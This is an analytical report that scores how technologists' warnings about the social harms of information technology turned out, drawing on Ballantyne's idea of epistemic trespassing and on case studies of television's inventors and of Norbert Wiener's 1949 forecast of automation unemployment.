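# How technologists' warnings about the social harms of information technology have turned out

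## What counts as an outside-field warning, and how to score one

Engineers and scientists have warned the public about information technology for most of its history. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1949 that automatic machines would bring mass unemployment. Computer engineers in the 1960s and 1970s warned about data banks and surveillance, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll warned against the internet in 1995. More recently, engineers who built social media have criticized its effects on users, and AI researchers have warned about jobs and about machines that escape human control.

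All of these people knew a great deal about machines or some branch of science, but the harms they described belong to other disciplines. Economists study unemployment, psychologists study loneliness and child development, and lawyers study privacy. Whether such warnings deserve attention depends partly on how earlier ones turned out, and checking that requires definitions and a scoring method.

In this report, a *technologist* is an engineer or scientist known for building information technology, or for work in another science, and not for studying the technology's effects on people. A *domain specialist* studies the kind of harm in question, such as an economist for unemployment. An *outside-field warning* is a technologist's public claim that a technology will cause a harm that another discipline studies.

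Whether someone is speaking inside or outside their field depends on the question. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist and argued in the 1970s that computers should stay out of therapy. Nobody was better placed to explain what the program did with a typed sentence. But a clinical psychologist would have evidence that he lacked on whether patients who confided in it got better or worse. His claim that computers should stay out of therapy was a moral one, which neither training settles. A single paragraph of an interview can contain all three kinds of claim.

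In interviews for *Advocacy*, 47 climate scientists struggled to say where their own expertise ended. Some thought their scientific training let them speak about a neighbouring field far better than a layperson could, though not as well as a specialist. The interviewees also worried about colleagues who move into other subjects without saying so to audiences who can't tell.

### Ballantyne on trespassing

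In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) gave the name "epistemic trespassers" to experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. He defines a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than a university discipline. An expert has enough of the field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. The leading example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and did not find the promised effects.

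Pauling is an easy case because the question was medical. Ballantyne is more interested in "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, since palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all hold part of the answer. Most outside-field warnings answer questions of this sort. Whether a new loom will put weavers out of work depends on what the loom can do, which the engineer knows, and on what happens to prices, wages and the demand for cloth, which the economist knows. So a technologist who warns about jobs has only part of the evidence. An economist who forecasts employment without knowing what next year's machines can do is likewise trespassing on engineering.

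Ballantyne argues that if you hold a view on a hybridized question and realise that you lack the other field's evidence or skills, you have learned that you formed your view in an unreliable way. This doesn't count directly against the view, but it is a reason to hold it less confidently unless you have some defence. Ballantyne considers three defences. You might know that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology. Your own evidence might be enough to settle the question, though then you'd have to explain why everybody else is still arguing. Or your skills might carry over to the other field.

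Technologists are most likely to claim that their skills carry over to the new field, and Ballantyne discusses this claim at the greatest length. Skills can transfer between very similar tasks. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. Transfer between less similar tasks often fails. Brazilian children who did correct sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People who know little about a subject also tend to overrate their grasp of it, so trespassers are badly placed to notice when their skills haven't transferred. Ballantyne says a track record in the new field would justify confidence, but newcomers don't have one. The resulting advice is to "never trespass alone"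 but to test one's answer on a colleague from the other field.

Others think this is too strict. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer. A student's forum essay, *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, points out that the transfer studies are mostly decades old, and that a good record of picking up new subjects quickly might substitute for a record in the subject itself. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that Ballantyne offers anecdotes and conjectures about harm but never shows that trespassing is bad for society on balance. Smith's objection seems fair, because showing that would require counting the trespassers who were right as well as those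 who, like Pauling, were wrong.

There is some evidence that understanding a device does not mean knowing what people will do with it. In *Pondering the Unpredictability of the Sociotechnical System*, the telecommunications engineer Robert Lucky (1991) reviewed his industry's forecasts. The Bell System launched the Picturephone, a video telephone, in 1971 at about $125 a month, expecting it to spread like a contagious disease once enough people had one, but it failed. For mobile telephones, an expensive market study made the opposite mistake, forecasting tiny demand. The second case gives domain specialists reason for caution too, because forecasting demand was the market researchers' own job, yet the engineers' dream proved closer to the truth than the study.

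### Four counts

A warning can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so we score each warning on four counts instead of calling it true or false: *direction* (whether the harm appeared), *size* (whether it was as large as the technologist said), *timing* (whether it came when the technologist said) and *cause* (whether the technology produced it in the way the technologist said).

In an invented case, a software engineer warns in 2000 that online booking will destroy half of a country's 40,000 travel-agency jobs by 2010, because customers will make their own bookings. The country still has 30,000 of those jobs in 2010, and 20,000 in 2018.

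The engineer was right about direction, since jobs fell. This is the easiest point to win, especially if the trade was already shrinking in the 1990s, so a scorer should look at the trend before the warning as well as after it. On size, the engineer forecast a loss of 20,000 jobs by 2010, but the country lost 10,000. Job losses can be counted, but researchers usually measure the size of a harm like loneliness in standard deviations, a unit based on the ordinary spread between people. On timing, the trade took eighteen years to lose half its jobs, not ten.

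Size and timing are easy to confuse here. Because the decline was slow, someone who scores the warning in 2010 will call it exaggerated, while someone who scores it in 2018 will call it accurate but eight years late. A scorer therefore has to judge size at the date the technologist named, and treat a later arrival as a matter of timing.

Cause is the hardest part of a warning to score. Agencies may have closed because of a recession, or because people travelled less. Suppose a cable company connected a few towns last, for reasons that had nothing to do with travel, so that hardly anyone there could book online before 2010. This is a *natural experiment*, in which an accident of history rather than the researcher decides who gets the technology first. If agency jobs in those towns fell by 10 per cent anyway, then about 4,000 of the country's 10,000 losses would probably have happened without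 online booking. That leaves about 6,000 losses caused by online booking, compared with the 20,000 the engineer forecast. The estimate depends on the assumption that the late towns were otherwise like the rest.

The score means little without a comparison to other forecasts. If labour economists in 2000 had forecast a loss of 7,000 jobs, they missed by 3,000, while the engineer missed by 10,000. If they had forecast no loss, they missed by as much as the engineer did, in the opposite direction, but only the engineer had warned of a real harm.

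Judging experts by their past predictions is an old proposal, but the philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that it can do everything its supporters hope. He argues that people use such tests mainly to extend trust they already have to new sources. A layperson who tries to rank rival experts from scratch is doing something much like trespassing on their field. The travel-agency case supports this, because working out how many jobs online booking destroyed is itself a task for labour economists. A scorer has to get the outcome from domain specialists, who may be the same people whose rival forecast is being tested.

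### Warnings that cannot be scored

Some claims cannot be proved false. "Machines will one day do most of the work" has no date, so it could always still come true. No outcome would refute a claim of value, such as "machines ought not to do this", though such claims often rest on a factual premise ("patients will be worse off") that can be scored separately. Other claims are too vague to be proved false. If an engineer says that television will change childhood, almost any later childhood would fit the claim.

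Some vague warnings can still be partly scored. If a technologist says that a device will make children read less, but gives no figure or year, we can still judge whether the direction was right, and perhaps the cause. Conditional warnings ("if nobody regulates this, then...") can be scored only where the condition held. Ballantyne recognises the conditional form as a proper way for experts to stay within their own field, but the more modestly a technologist speaks, the harder the warning is to check. A claim that can't be scored, such as a moral objection, may still be correct, but it can't add to anyone's forecasting record.

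### Three traps

*Selection bias* is the distortion that arises when people remember and count only the famous hits or the famous misses. People retell warnings that failed comically or that look prophetic, while dull or half-right warnings are overlooked, as are harms that no technologist foresaw. A handful of well-known warnings can show how outsiders go right or wrong, but not how often. Measuring a success rate takes something like a forecasting tournament, in which everybody answers the same dated questions and the organisers score every answer.

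Hindsight makes whatever happened seem obvious. Lucky observed that the needs of society "seem calculable only in retrospect". The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is an example from outside computing. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic following, and two theories about the timing of epidemics pointed to a return at about that date. The government's advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in a small number of people, and the press treated the affair as incompetence. A scorer has to record the forecast as a failure, but whether the forecasters reasoned badly depends on what they could have known in March 1976.

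A *self-defeating forecast* is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, and programmers warned that on 1 January 2000 those programs would read 00 as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little broke. People still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason. Skeptics point to countries that spent much less and also had little trouble. Those who credit the repairs reply that these countries depended less on old software and ran commercial programs that the vendors had already fixed.

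The excuse that action prevented the predicted harm can be tested by looking at places where nobody acted. It fails for swine flu. The vaccination campaign reached only about 40 million of 200 million Americans, yet the disease did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so vaccination cannot explain its absence. The excuse is more plausible for the American scare over nitrites in cured meat. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. In 1978 regulators ordered lower doses of nitrite and an additive that blocks the reaction, and within a year of the start of a strict monitoring programme nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Critics later called the episode an unfounded scare, but by then the industry had removed most of what the scientists were worried about.

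### A count of false alarms

The nitrite and swine flu cases both come from the largest attempt to find out how often alarms prove false, a chapter called *The precautionary principle and false alarms* in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. Hansen and Tickner wrote it to correct a selection bias in the agency's first volume, published in 2001, which covered only warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. The editors of that volume had asked industry representatives for examples of governments acting on false alarms, but received none they thought suitable.

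Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases in which somebody had alleged a false alarm. They then checked each against reviews by international bodies, or failing that by national agencies, or failing that against journal articles. To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to meet two conditions: authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk, and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not there. Four cases passed: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. By the entries in the chapter's own table, the other 84 divide like this:

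| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Science undecided | 32 |
| Alarm raised, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk would create another | 6 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. Their figures support this less strongly than they appear to. They list four false alarms among 88 cases, but 32 of the 88 had no verdict, so four in 88 is not the false-alarm rate. Of the 32 alarms that the table clearly marks as real or false, one in eight was false.

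The definition matters more because it concerns mistaken regulation, and a warning can be mistaken without any government acting on it. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is among the 11 unregulated alarms because health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout. Not all 11 were wrong (one concerns the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure users), but the list must contain more than four failed warnings.

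The label "real" is open to challenge too. When Hansen and colleagues first published the analysis in 2007, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that they had counted highly uncertain risks as real. He said they had, for instance, treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, which could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner grant that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and they printed the full list so that others could try.

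The review is more useful for its method than for evidence about information technology. All its cases concern health, food or the environment, and most came from four works by critics of such alarms, so the sample consists of disputes that were already notorious. It covers computing and telephony only as physical hazards. The table lists mobile phones as undecided and puts video display terminals among the risks that critics had defined too narrowly. No cases concern jobs, privacy or friendship, where researchers have no equivalent of a dose or a tumour count. The sample also includes warnings from insiders, such as the government's own influenza experts, who raised the alarm over swine flu.

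## Television's inventors on what television did to children and culture

Television makes a useful first case because researchers have studied it for seventy years, and because it reached some towns and countries later than others, which gave them natural experiments. Some of its harshest critics had helped make it possible. Writers on the subject keep quoting Lee de Forest, whose amplifying tube made radio broadcasting practical, and Vladimir Zworykin and Philo Farnsworth, rivals with the two best American claims to have invented electronic television. None of the three had studied children or audiences.

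### What the inventors said

De Forest's January 1947 letter to the National Association of Broadcasters was about radio, though people often quote it as a verdict on television. Few Americans owned a television set at the time. He wrote the letter at 73 for the fortieth anniversary of his tube, the audion, as New Zealand Listener's *Embittered Parent* (1947) reported. "What have you gentlemen done with my child?" he asked. He had meant radio to bring people fine music and raise their intelligence, and he complained that broadcasters had filled it with advertisements. NAEB (1947), the newsletter of an association of educational broadcasters, reprinted a fuller version from the New York Times, in which de Forest also attacked soap operas, said that bedtime stories rendered children "psychopathic", and accused the industry of keeping radio at the mental level of a thirteen-year-old.

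Zworykin, who ran television research at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), criticized television for almost thirty years, and his complaint changed over that time. On 18 September 1954, the day of a Princeton seminar in honour of his retirement, he told the New York Times, "Television as entertainment I don't like." He had thought of television as an extension of human sight. In that remark he expressed a preference and did not claim that television harmed anybody. The quotation comes from *ZWORYKIN, Vladimir* (2018) on RepeatRight, a quotation site that gives newspaper page references.

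In February 1975 Vladimir Zworykin told the Associated Press that television carried too much violence and crime, that people were "hypnotized by it" and that it was "contaminating our society". In July he gave a fuller account in an oral history interview on electrical engineering, which the encyclopedia entry *Zworykin, Vladimir* reprints in part. He said that broadcasters earned money according to the number of viewers and that their surveys showed worse programmes drew more people. So they showed violence and murder, which "sometimes teach youngsters to do them in actuality". He said he felt guilty for his indirect part in this, but he blamed the way the technology was used. He also predicted that cheap video discs would soon let anyone sell violent or pornographic pictures around the world, and that nobody would be able to control it. Such a trade soon developed, though more through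 videotape than discs.

Zworykin gave his last interview in July 1981, just before his ninety-second birthday. The journalist Steve North, who recorded it for radio, recalled in HuffPost that Zworykin admired the colour picture and then raised his voice about the programmes, saying, "I would never let my children even come close to this thing!" When North asked what was wrong, Zworykin mentioned sex but not violence.

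The line people repeat most often is "I hate what they've done to my child". The University of Pittsburgh, where Zworykin took his doctorate, prints it without a date, together with a remark that he would never let his own children watch. No original source for the "my child" sentence has been found. The remark about his children is close to what he told North, while the "my child" sentence is close to what de Forest wrote in 1947, so somebody may have confused the two men. The joke that his favourite part of a television was the off switch is better documented. Abramson's *Zworykin, Pioneer of Television* lists a magazine article of February 1980 with the joke in its title.

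We know Farnsworth's opinion of television mostly through his family. Postman's profile for Time magazine, *Electrical Engineer PHILO FARNSWORTH*, quotes his son Kent, who said his father came to see television as "kind of a monster" on which people squandered much of their time, and banned it from the household. Farnsworth later softened. According to TV Technology's *NASA Wins Emmy for Televised Apollo Moonlanding* (2009), his widow recalled in 1996 that when they watched Neil Armstrong land on the moon, he turned to her and said, "Pem, this has made it all worthwhile." The J. Willard Marriott Library's summary of an interview taped in 1977 already records both his lack of interest in programmes and the impression the landing made on him. His ban was a private household rule rather than a public warning, so he belongs in this case only as a witness to how the inventors felt.

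### What a researcher could check

None of these remarks includes a date or a figure, and the men were mostly describing harms that they thought had already happened. "Contaminating our society" is too vague to test, but the remarks also contain more definite claims. Zworykin said that violent programmes teach young people to commit violence. De Forest and Farnsworth thought that poor programmes damaged children's minds or wasted their time, which ought to show up in test scores and schooling. De Forest and Zworykin both believed that commercial broadcasting lowered public culture. Culture is partly a matter of taste, but researchers can measure political knowledge and voting.

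Researchers had begun studying television's effects on children by the time Zworykin retired. In *Television and the Child* (1958), the social psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and her colleagues A. N. Oppenheim and Pamela Vince studied several thousand English children aged about ten to fourteen. They matched children who had television at home with children of the same age, sex, intelligence and social class who did not. Matching cannot remove every difference between families that buy a set early and families that wait, so it was valuable that they also tested children in Norwich before and after the local transmitter opened. The viewers were no more aggressive than the non-viewers. They read less at first, then mostly went back to books. Younger and less able children gained a little knowledge, while bright ones fell slightly behind.

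Wilbur Schramm, Jack Lyle and Edwin Parker reached a similar view in *Television in the Lives of Our Children* (1961), after surveying about 6,000 children in the United States and Canada. Children in a Canadian town with television started school with vocabularies about a year ahead of children in a similar town without it, but the lead was gone by sixth grade. They concluded that some television harms some children under some conditions, but most television probably does most children little harm or good.

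A scientific committee advising the US Surgeon General was a little more worried in 1972. Drawing on a million dollars' worth of new research, it reported a "preliminary and tentative" indication that violent television causes aggression, chiefly in children already inclined to it and only in some settings. The committee's independence was questionable because the government had let the television networks veto candidates for membership. They rejected seven, including the psychologist Albert Bandura, in whose experiments children had copied filmed aggression. The Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, nevertheless told a Senate committee that the evidence justified action.

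### Violence

Psychologists have since run hundreds of studies of violent entertainment. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a 2003 review of the field by a group of psychologists, concluded that exposure makes aggressive behaviour more likely, with larger effects on mild aggression than on severe. For severe aggression, it reported correlations between 0.13 and 0.32. Squaring these gives the share of variation that exposure and severe aggression have in common, roughly 2 to 10 per cent.

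Other psychologists think even this is too high. Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn (2009) argued that journals favour studies that find an effect, and that many measures of aggression don't measure violence well. In a typical experiment, aggression is measured by how loud a burst of noise a student chooses to send to a stranger. After correcting for these problems, they estimated a correlation of about 0.08, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in aggression.

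Researchers could study television's effects on children outside the laboratory in places that received it late. In the early 1970s the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams found a Canadian town in a valley with no television signal, which she called "Notel". Her team observed young schoolchildren in playgrounds there and in two similar towns that already had television. Two years after the signal arrived, physical aggression among the Notel children had risen by 160 per cent, with no significant change in the other two towns. But the team followed only 45 children in all three towns combined. When television came to the remote island of St Helena in 1995, Tony Charlton and colleagues compared young children's behaviour before and after, and found no increase in bad behaviour. They credited the island's close community, where most adults knew whose child was misbehaving. Two small places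 can't settle the matter, but the contrast fits the 1972 committee's idea that the setting matters.

The US Federal Communications Commission made a much larger experiment possible when, in autumn 1948, it stopped issuing licences for new television stations until 1952 while it sorted out problems such as interference between channels. Some cities therefore had television several years before others. In 1982 the psychologist Karen Hennigan and colleagues compared crime in early and late cities. Violent crime did not jump first in the early cities and then in the late ones, as it should have if television made people violent soon after it arrived. Petty theft did jump in each group at about the time television spread there. Hennigan's team suggested that programmes and advertisements full of comfortable homes made poorer viewers resent what they lacked, a harm that neither Zworykin nor de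 Forest had mentioned.

### Ten thousand murders a year

Brandon Centerwall, a psychiatrist and epidemiologist at the University of Washington, wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1992 that without television the United States would have had 10,000 fewer murders, 70,000 fewer rapes and 700,000 fewer assaults causing injury each year.

Centerwall's argument depended on South Africa, whose government kept television out until 1975. Between 1945 and 1974, the homicide rate among white Americans rose from 3.0 to 5.8 per 100,000, and Canada's rate rose by a similar proportion. Among white South Africans it fell from 2.7 to 2.5. Centerwall argued that television does its damage in early childhood, so the effect on homicide should appear ten to fifteen years after the first broadcasts, when those children have grown up. In 1989 he predicted that the white South African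 rate would double between 1985 and 1990. The rate had reached 5.8 by 1987, and *Believe it*, an article in AFA Journal, the magazine of a Christian group that campaigns against indecent broadcasting, called this a prediction come true.

The forecast is weaker than it looks, because the same article reports that the rate had already risen by 56 per cent by 1983. Centerwall was extending a rise that was more than half complete. The early rise also weakens his explanation, since children who first saw television at the age of six in 1975 were only fourteen in 1983, too young to account for much of a country's homicide. South Africa in the 1980s had other reasons for violence, including the uprising against apartheid.

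Evidence from other countries gives the theory little support. In 1997 the criminologists Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins checked France, West Germany, Italy and Japan and found nothing like the doubling that Centerwall's account required. In the United States, violence peaked in the early 1990s and then plummeted while Americans went on watching television, as the textbook chapter *Television Violence* points out. The FBI counted nearly 24,000 murders in 1992 and about 15,500 in 1999. If television was still responsible for 10,000 murders a year, those from all other causes must have dropped from about 14,000 to 5,500 in seven years. A defender of Centerwall could say that those other causes did improve dramatically, but would then have to explain why they couldn't also have produced the earlier rise.

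### Children's minds

The licence freeze also helped the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008) test whether early television harmed learning. They used test scores from about 300,000 American pupils who were in the sixth, ninth and twelfth grades in 1965. In a city that got television in 1948, all three groups had lived with it for most of their early childhood. In a city that got it in 1954, the sixth-graders had lived with it from about the age of one, while the twelfth-graders were already at school when it arrived. If television harmed learning, sixth-graders should score worse relative to twelfth-graders in the late city than in the early one.

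Gentzkow and Shapiro found no such harm. Their best estimate was that each extra year of television before school raised adolescent test scores by 0.02 SD, or about a third of a point on an IQ-style scale. They could rule out average harm greater than 0.03 SD per year. The gains were largest for children whose parents spoke another language at home or whose mothers had not finished high school. These results agree with the vocabulary lead Schramm and his colleagues found in 1961, and they contradict the idea that 1950s murder mysteries and soap operas stunted a generation.

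"Sesame Street" began in November 1969 with the aim of preparing poor children for school. Many public stations broadcast it on ultra-high-frequency channels, whose signals travelled less far and came in badly on many sets. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2019) used this accident to test the programme's effects, comparing children in places with good and bad reception. Children who were under school age when the programme began were about 14 per cent less likely to fall behind their proper grade if they lived where reception was strong. Boys, Black children and children in poor areas benefited most. Kearney and Levine found no clear effects on how far the children went in school or what they earned.

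In Norway the result was the opposite. Until the 1980s most Norwegians could watch only the public broadcaster, which showed few hours of television a day. Cable then brought commercial channels to some municipalities earlier than others, and the timing depended more on the practicalities of laying cable than on local families. Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed (2019) compared boys with different exposure to the new channels, using the ability tests that young men take before military service. Boys with more exposure scored lower and were less likely to finish high school. The losses seemed greatest among sons of educated parents. The economists attributed the losses to light entertainment crowding out reading and other demanding pastimes.

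### Public culture

De Forest's most general complaint was that broadcasters catered to people they took for fools and the public got duller as a result. The evidence is more favourable to the inventors on this point than on crime or schoolwork.

Gentzkow (2006) again used the dates when television reached American cities, this time to study elections. Where it arrived, people bought fewer newspapers, listened to less radio, knew less about politics and voted less. He attributed between a quarter and a half of the fall in American turnout since the 1950s to television. On this evidence, de Forest misjudged radio, which carried more political news than the television that displaced it.

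In Italy in the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's private channels spread unevenly because they depended on whichever local transmitters his company could buy. They showed films, game shows and soap operas, and almost no news until the 1990s. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) found that towns with early access gave Berlusconi's new party nearly one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and that the difference lasted for five elections. People who had watched the channels as children were less interested in civic life as adults and did worse on tests of literacy and arithmetic. The gain was a small part of the party's 21 per cent, but the channels had not been campaigning for anyone when those children were watching.

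### Why the programmes mattered

Preschool viewing helped American children a little in the 1950s and "Sesame Street" helped poor children in the 1970s, but commercial entertainment harmed Norwegian boys. The television set itself, by keeping children still or flashing light at them, should have had effects in roughly the same direction each time, since the sets worked in much the same way. The programmes differed, and so did what the children would otherwise have been doing. An evening of American television exposed a child to English that nobody spoke at home, whereas a game show could take a Norwegian boy away from a house full of books.

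Zworykin came closest to explaining television's effect on children when he said that paying broadcasters by the size of their audience would fill the screen with worse programmes, and that the technology could carry good programmes or bad ones. Neither he nor de Forest considered what children would be doing if they weren't watching. American television in the 1950s was already commercial and full of gunfights, but it did not lower test scores. Bad programmes do most damage when they replace something better, so the same complaint about children's screens can be right for some families and not others.

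### The scores

| Count | Inventors | Specialists, 1958 to 1972 | Centerwall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Mixed: some support on aggression and civic life, wrong on American schoolwork | Mostly right | Unproven |
| Size | No figures, but language far too strong | About right | Far too large |
| Timing | Cannot be scored, since they described the present | Gave no dates | Right in South Africa, wrong in the United States after the early 1990s |
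| Cause | Zworykin partly right about ratings and programmes | Right that effects depend on the child and the setting | Poorly supported |

The specialists were more accurate than the inventors, but they had an easier task. They spoke after measuring something, and Schramm's claim about some children under some conditions was so cautious that only a large, uniform effect could have refuted it. They also focused on children, so they said little about voting, where television may have had a larger effect on adults. The inventors noticed that something was wrong with public life before anyone had measured it, but they could not say how much was wrong, and they blamed television for damage to children's minds that does not appear in American test scores.

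Centerwall, who was not an engineer, made the largest error about the size of television's effect. He was a trained researcher with data and a method, but he was writing about murder, a subject for criminologists, and his argument failed when Zimring and Hawkins tested it on four more countries.

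## Mass unemployment: Norbert Wiener in 1949 and AI scientists since 2016

Norbert Wiener's warning about jobs is much easier to check than the warnings of television's inventors, because he gave dates and a yardstick for size, while they gave no dates or figures. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on automatic aiming for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. In 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, a book on how machines and animals steer themselves by sensing the results of their own actions, which engineers call feedback. Few people understood self-correcting machines better, but he had no training in economics. In a 1950 passage that the linguist Mark Liberman quotes in Language Log's *AI panics*, Wiener wrote that the dates when industry would adopt the new machines were largely economic matters, "on which I am not an expert".

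### The letter to Walter Reuther

On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. He had turned down a large corporation's request for advice on automatic control mechanisms. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener 1949) describes the system he would have recommended. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from instruments such as photoelectric cells and thermometers and use them to move shafts and other machinery. Sensors would report the position of the shafts back to the computer so that it could correct its errors. The owner could give the machine a new job by loading a new tape of instructions. Because the apparatus was so flexible and could be mass-produced, Wiener thought it would lead to "the factory without employees", and he gave the example of an automobile assembly line.

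Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise under any conditions "in some ten to twenty years", or between August 1959 and August 1969. But if war took workers into the armed forces and industry had to replace them at once, he thought large-scale unemployment might well follow within two years.

Wiener expected the new machines to replace simple judgement, in offices as well as factories, as earlier machines had replaced muscle. He considered an automatic machine the economic equivalent of a slave, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the conditions of slave labour. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular book of 1950, he wrote that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". In an essay that the New York Times commissioned in 1949 but did not print at the time, he had already written that the routine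 factory worker might become "not worth hiring at any price" (extract in io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*).

According to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), Wiener had decided during the war that he might have a duty to tell the public about developments that could harm it. He told Reuther that he would support the union if it got hold of the machines first and used the profits for labour, or if it tried to suppress the idea altogether. Reuther replied with interest and the two later met, but they never produced the joint plan Wiener wanted.

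### Checking the dates

The United States has monthly unemployment figures for the whole period, and annual estimates for the 1930s.

| Date | Unemployment rate | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | About 25% | Worst year of the depression |
| October 1949 | 7.9% | Peak of the recession in which Wiener was writing |
| June 1950 | 5.4% | Korean War begins |
| June 1952 | 3.0% | Two years into the war |
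| May 1961 | 7.1% | Worst month of Wiener's ten-to-twenty-year period |
| August 1969 | 3.5% | End of that period |

Wiener's main forecast, mass unemployment, was wrong by a wide margin. Even in its worst month between 1959 and 1969, unemployment was lower than in October 1949, two months after he wrote the letter, and far below its 1930s levels.

The wartime forecast did no better, though it is debatable whether its condition was met. The Korean War took the American armed forces from about 1.5 million people to 3.6 million in two years, drawing workers away from employers, and unemployment fell. Wiener might have replied that he meant a much bigger war. In a 1950 news report, reposted by the blog Afflictor, he spoke of war with Russia and said the automatic age could take up to five years to arrive. The Korean War did produce some of the concentrated effort he expected. In 1952 MIT engineers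 funded by the Air Force demonstrated a milling machine that followed instructions on punched tape. But such machines spread slowly and still needed people to program, load and repair them.

Wiener thought events were proving him right. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". In a 1964 book, he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". Someone judging his forecast in 1961, when unemployment was at 7 per cent and machines were spreading through the factories, might have credited him with predicting the direction of change but waited to see whether unemployment would rise as far as he had warned.

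### The scientists' memorandum of 1964

Many Americans shared Wiener's alarm by then. In 1963 Life magazine showed an automatic machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace (Akst, 2013). On 22 March 1964, four days after Wiener's death, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

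The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that industry could now produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. Since most people depend on a job for their income, displaced workers could not buy what the machines made, and more people would lose work as a result. The committee noted that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out those who had given up looking. It asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income, whether or not anyone in it worked.

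The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the industrial chemist Irving Laucks, the computing writer Alice Mary Hilton and Gerard Piel, publisher of Scientific American. Gunnar Myrdal, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, also signed, as did the economists Ben Seligman and Robert Theobald. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* gives a longer list of 34 names, including the economist Robert Heilbroner. Most economists, however, rejected the argument.

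Two of the committee's claims were definite enough to test. It suggested that if machines took over service work, private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. Private employers outside farming added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The committee also said that unemployment among Black Americans could not be expected to drop substantially. The rate for non-white workers fell from nearly 10 per cent in 1964 to 6.4 per cent in 1969, but was still about twice the white rate.

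### The economists' answer

Robert Solow, an MIT economist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on growth, had answered this kind of argument two years before the memorandum. In a July 1962 article, which MIT's Technology Review reprinted in part as *52 Years Ago* (2014), he granted that new machines could wipe out the value of a skill someone had spent a lifetime acquiring. He wanted society to bear part of that loss, through retraining or tax relief. But he called these "problems of adjustment, not of catastrophe". He thought it was a fallacy that work could run out while people still wanted more goods and wanted to work for them.

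In 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, whose members included Solow and Reuther. In February 1966 the commission published *Technology and the American Economy*, whose central claim was that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission reasoned that if each worker produces 2.8 per cent more every year and the labour force grows by 1.9 per cent, sales of goods and services must grow by over 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady, allowing for slightly shorter working hours. If sales grow more slowly, unemployment rises, even without a major new invention.

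The commission used this to explain the 1950s. National output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960, down from 5.2 per cent in the six years before, while the labour force grew faster. From 1960 to 1965 output grew by about 4.6 per cent a year and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent, although productivity kept rising. Tax cuts in 1964 helped by leaving people more to spend. This is good evidence against the memorandum, because if machines had been destroying the need for labour, extra spending should not have brought so many people back to work. The committee could have answered that military spending was propping up employment. The Vietnam War was adding to that spending by 1966, but most of the fall in unemployment came before the war's largest costs.

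Reuther signed the report, seventeen years after Wiener had written to him. He and several other members added a comment regretting that it lacked urgency, but they agreed that the problems of the next decade could be solved economically and that the obstacles were political.

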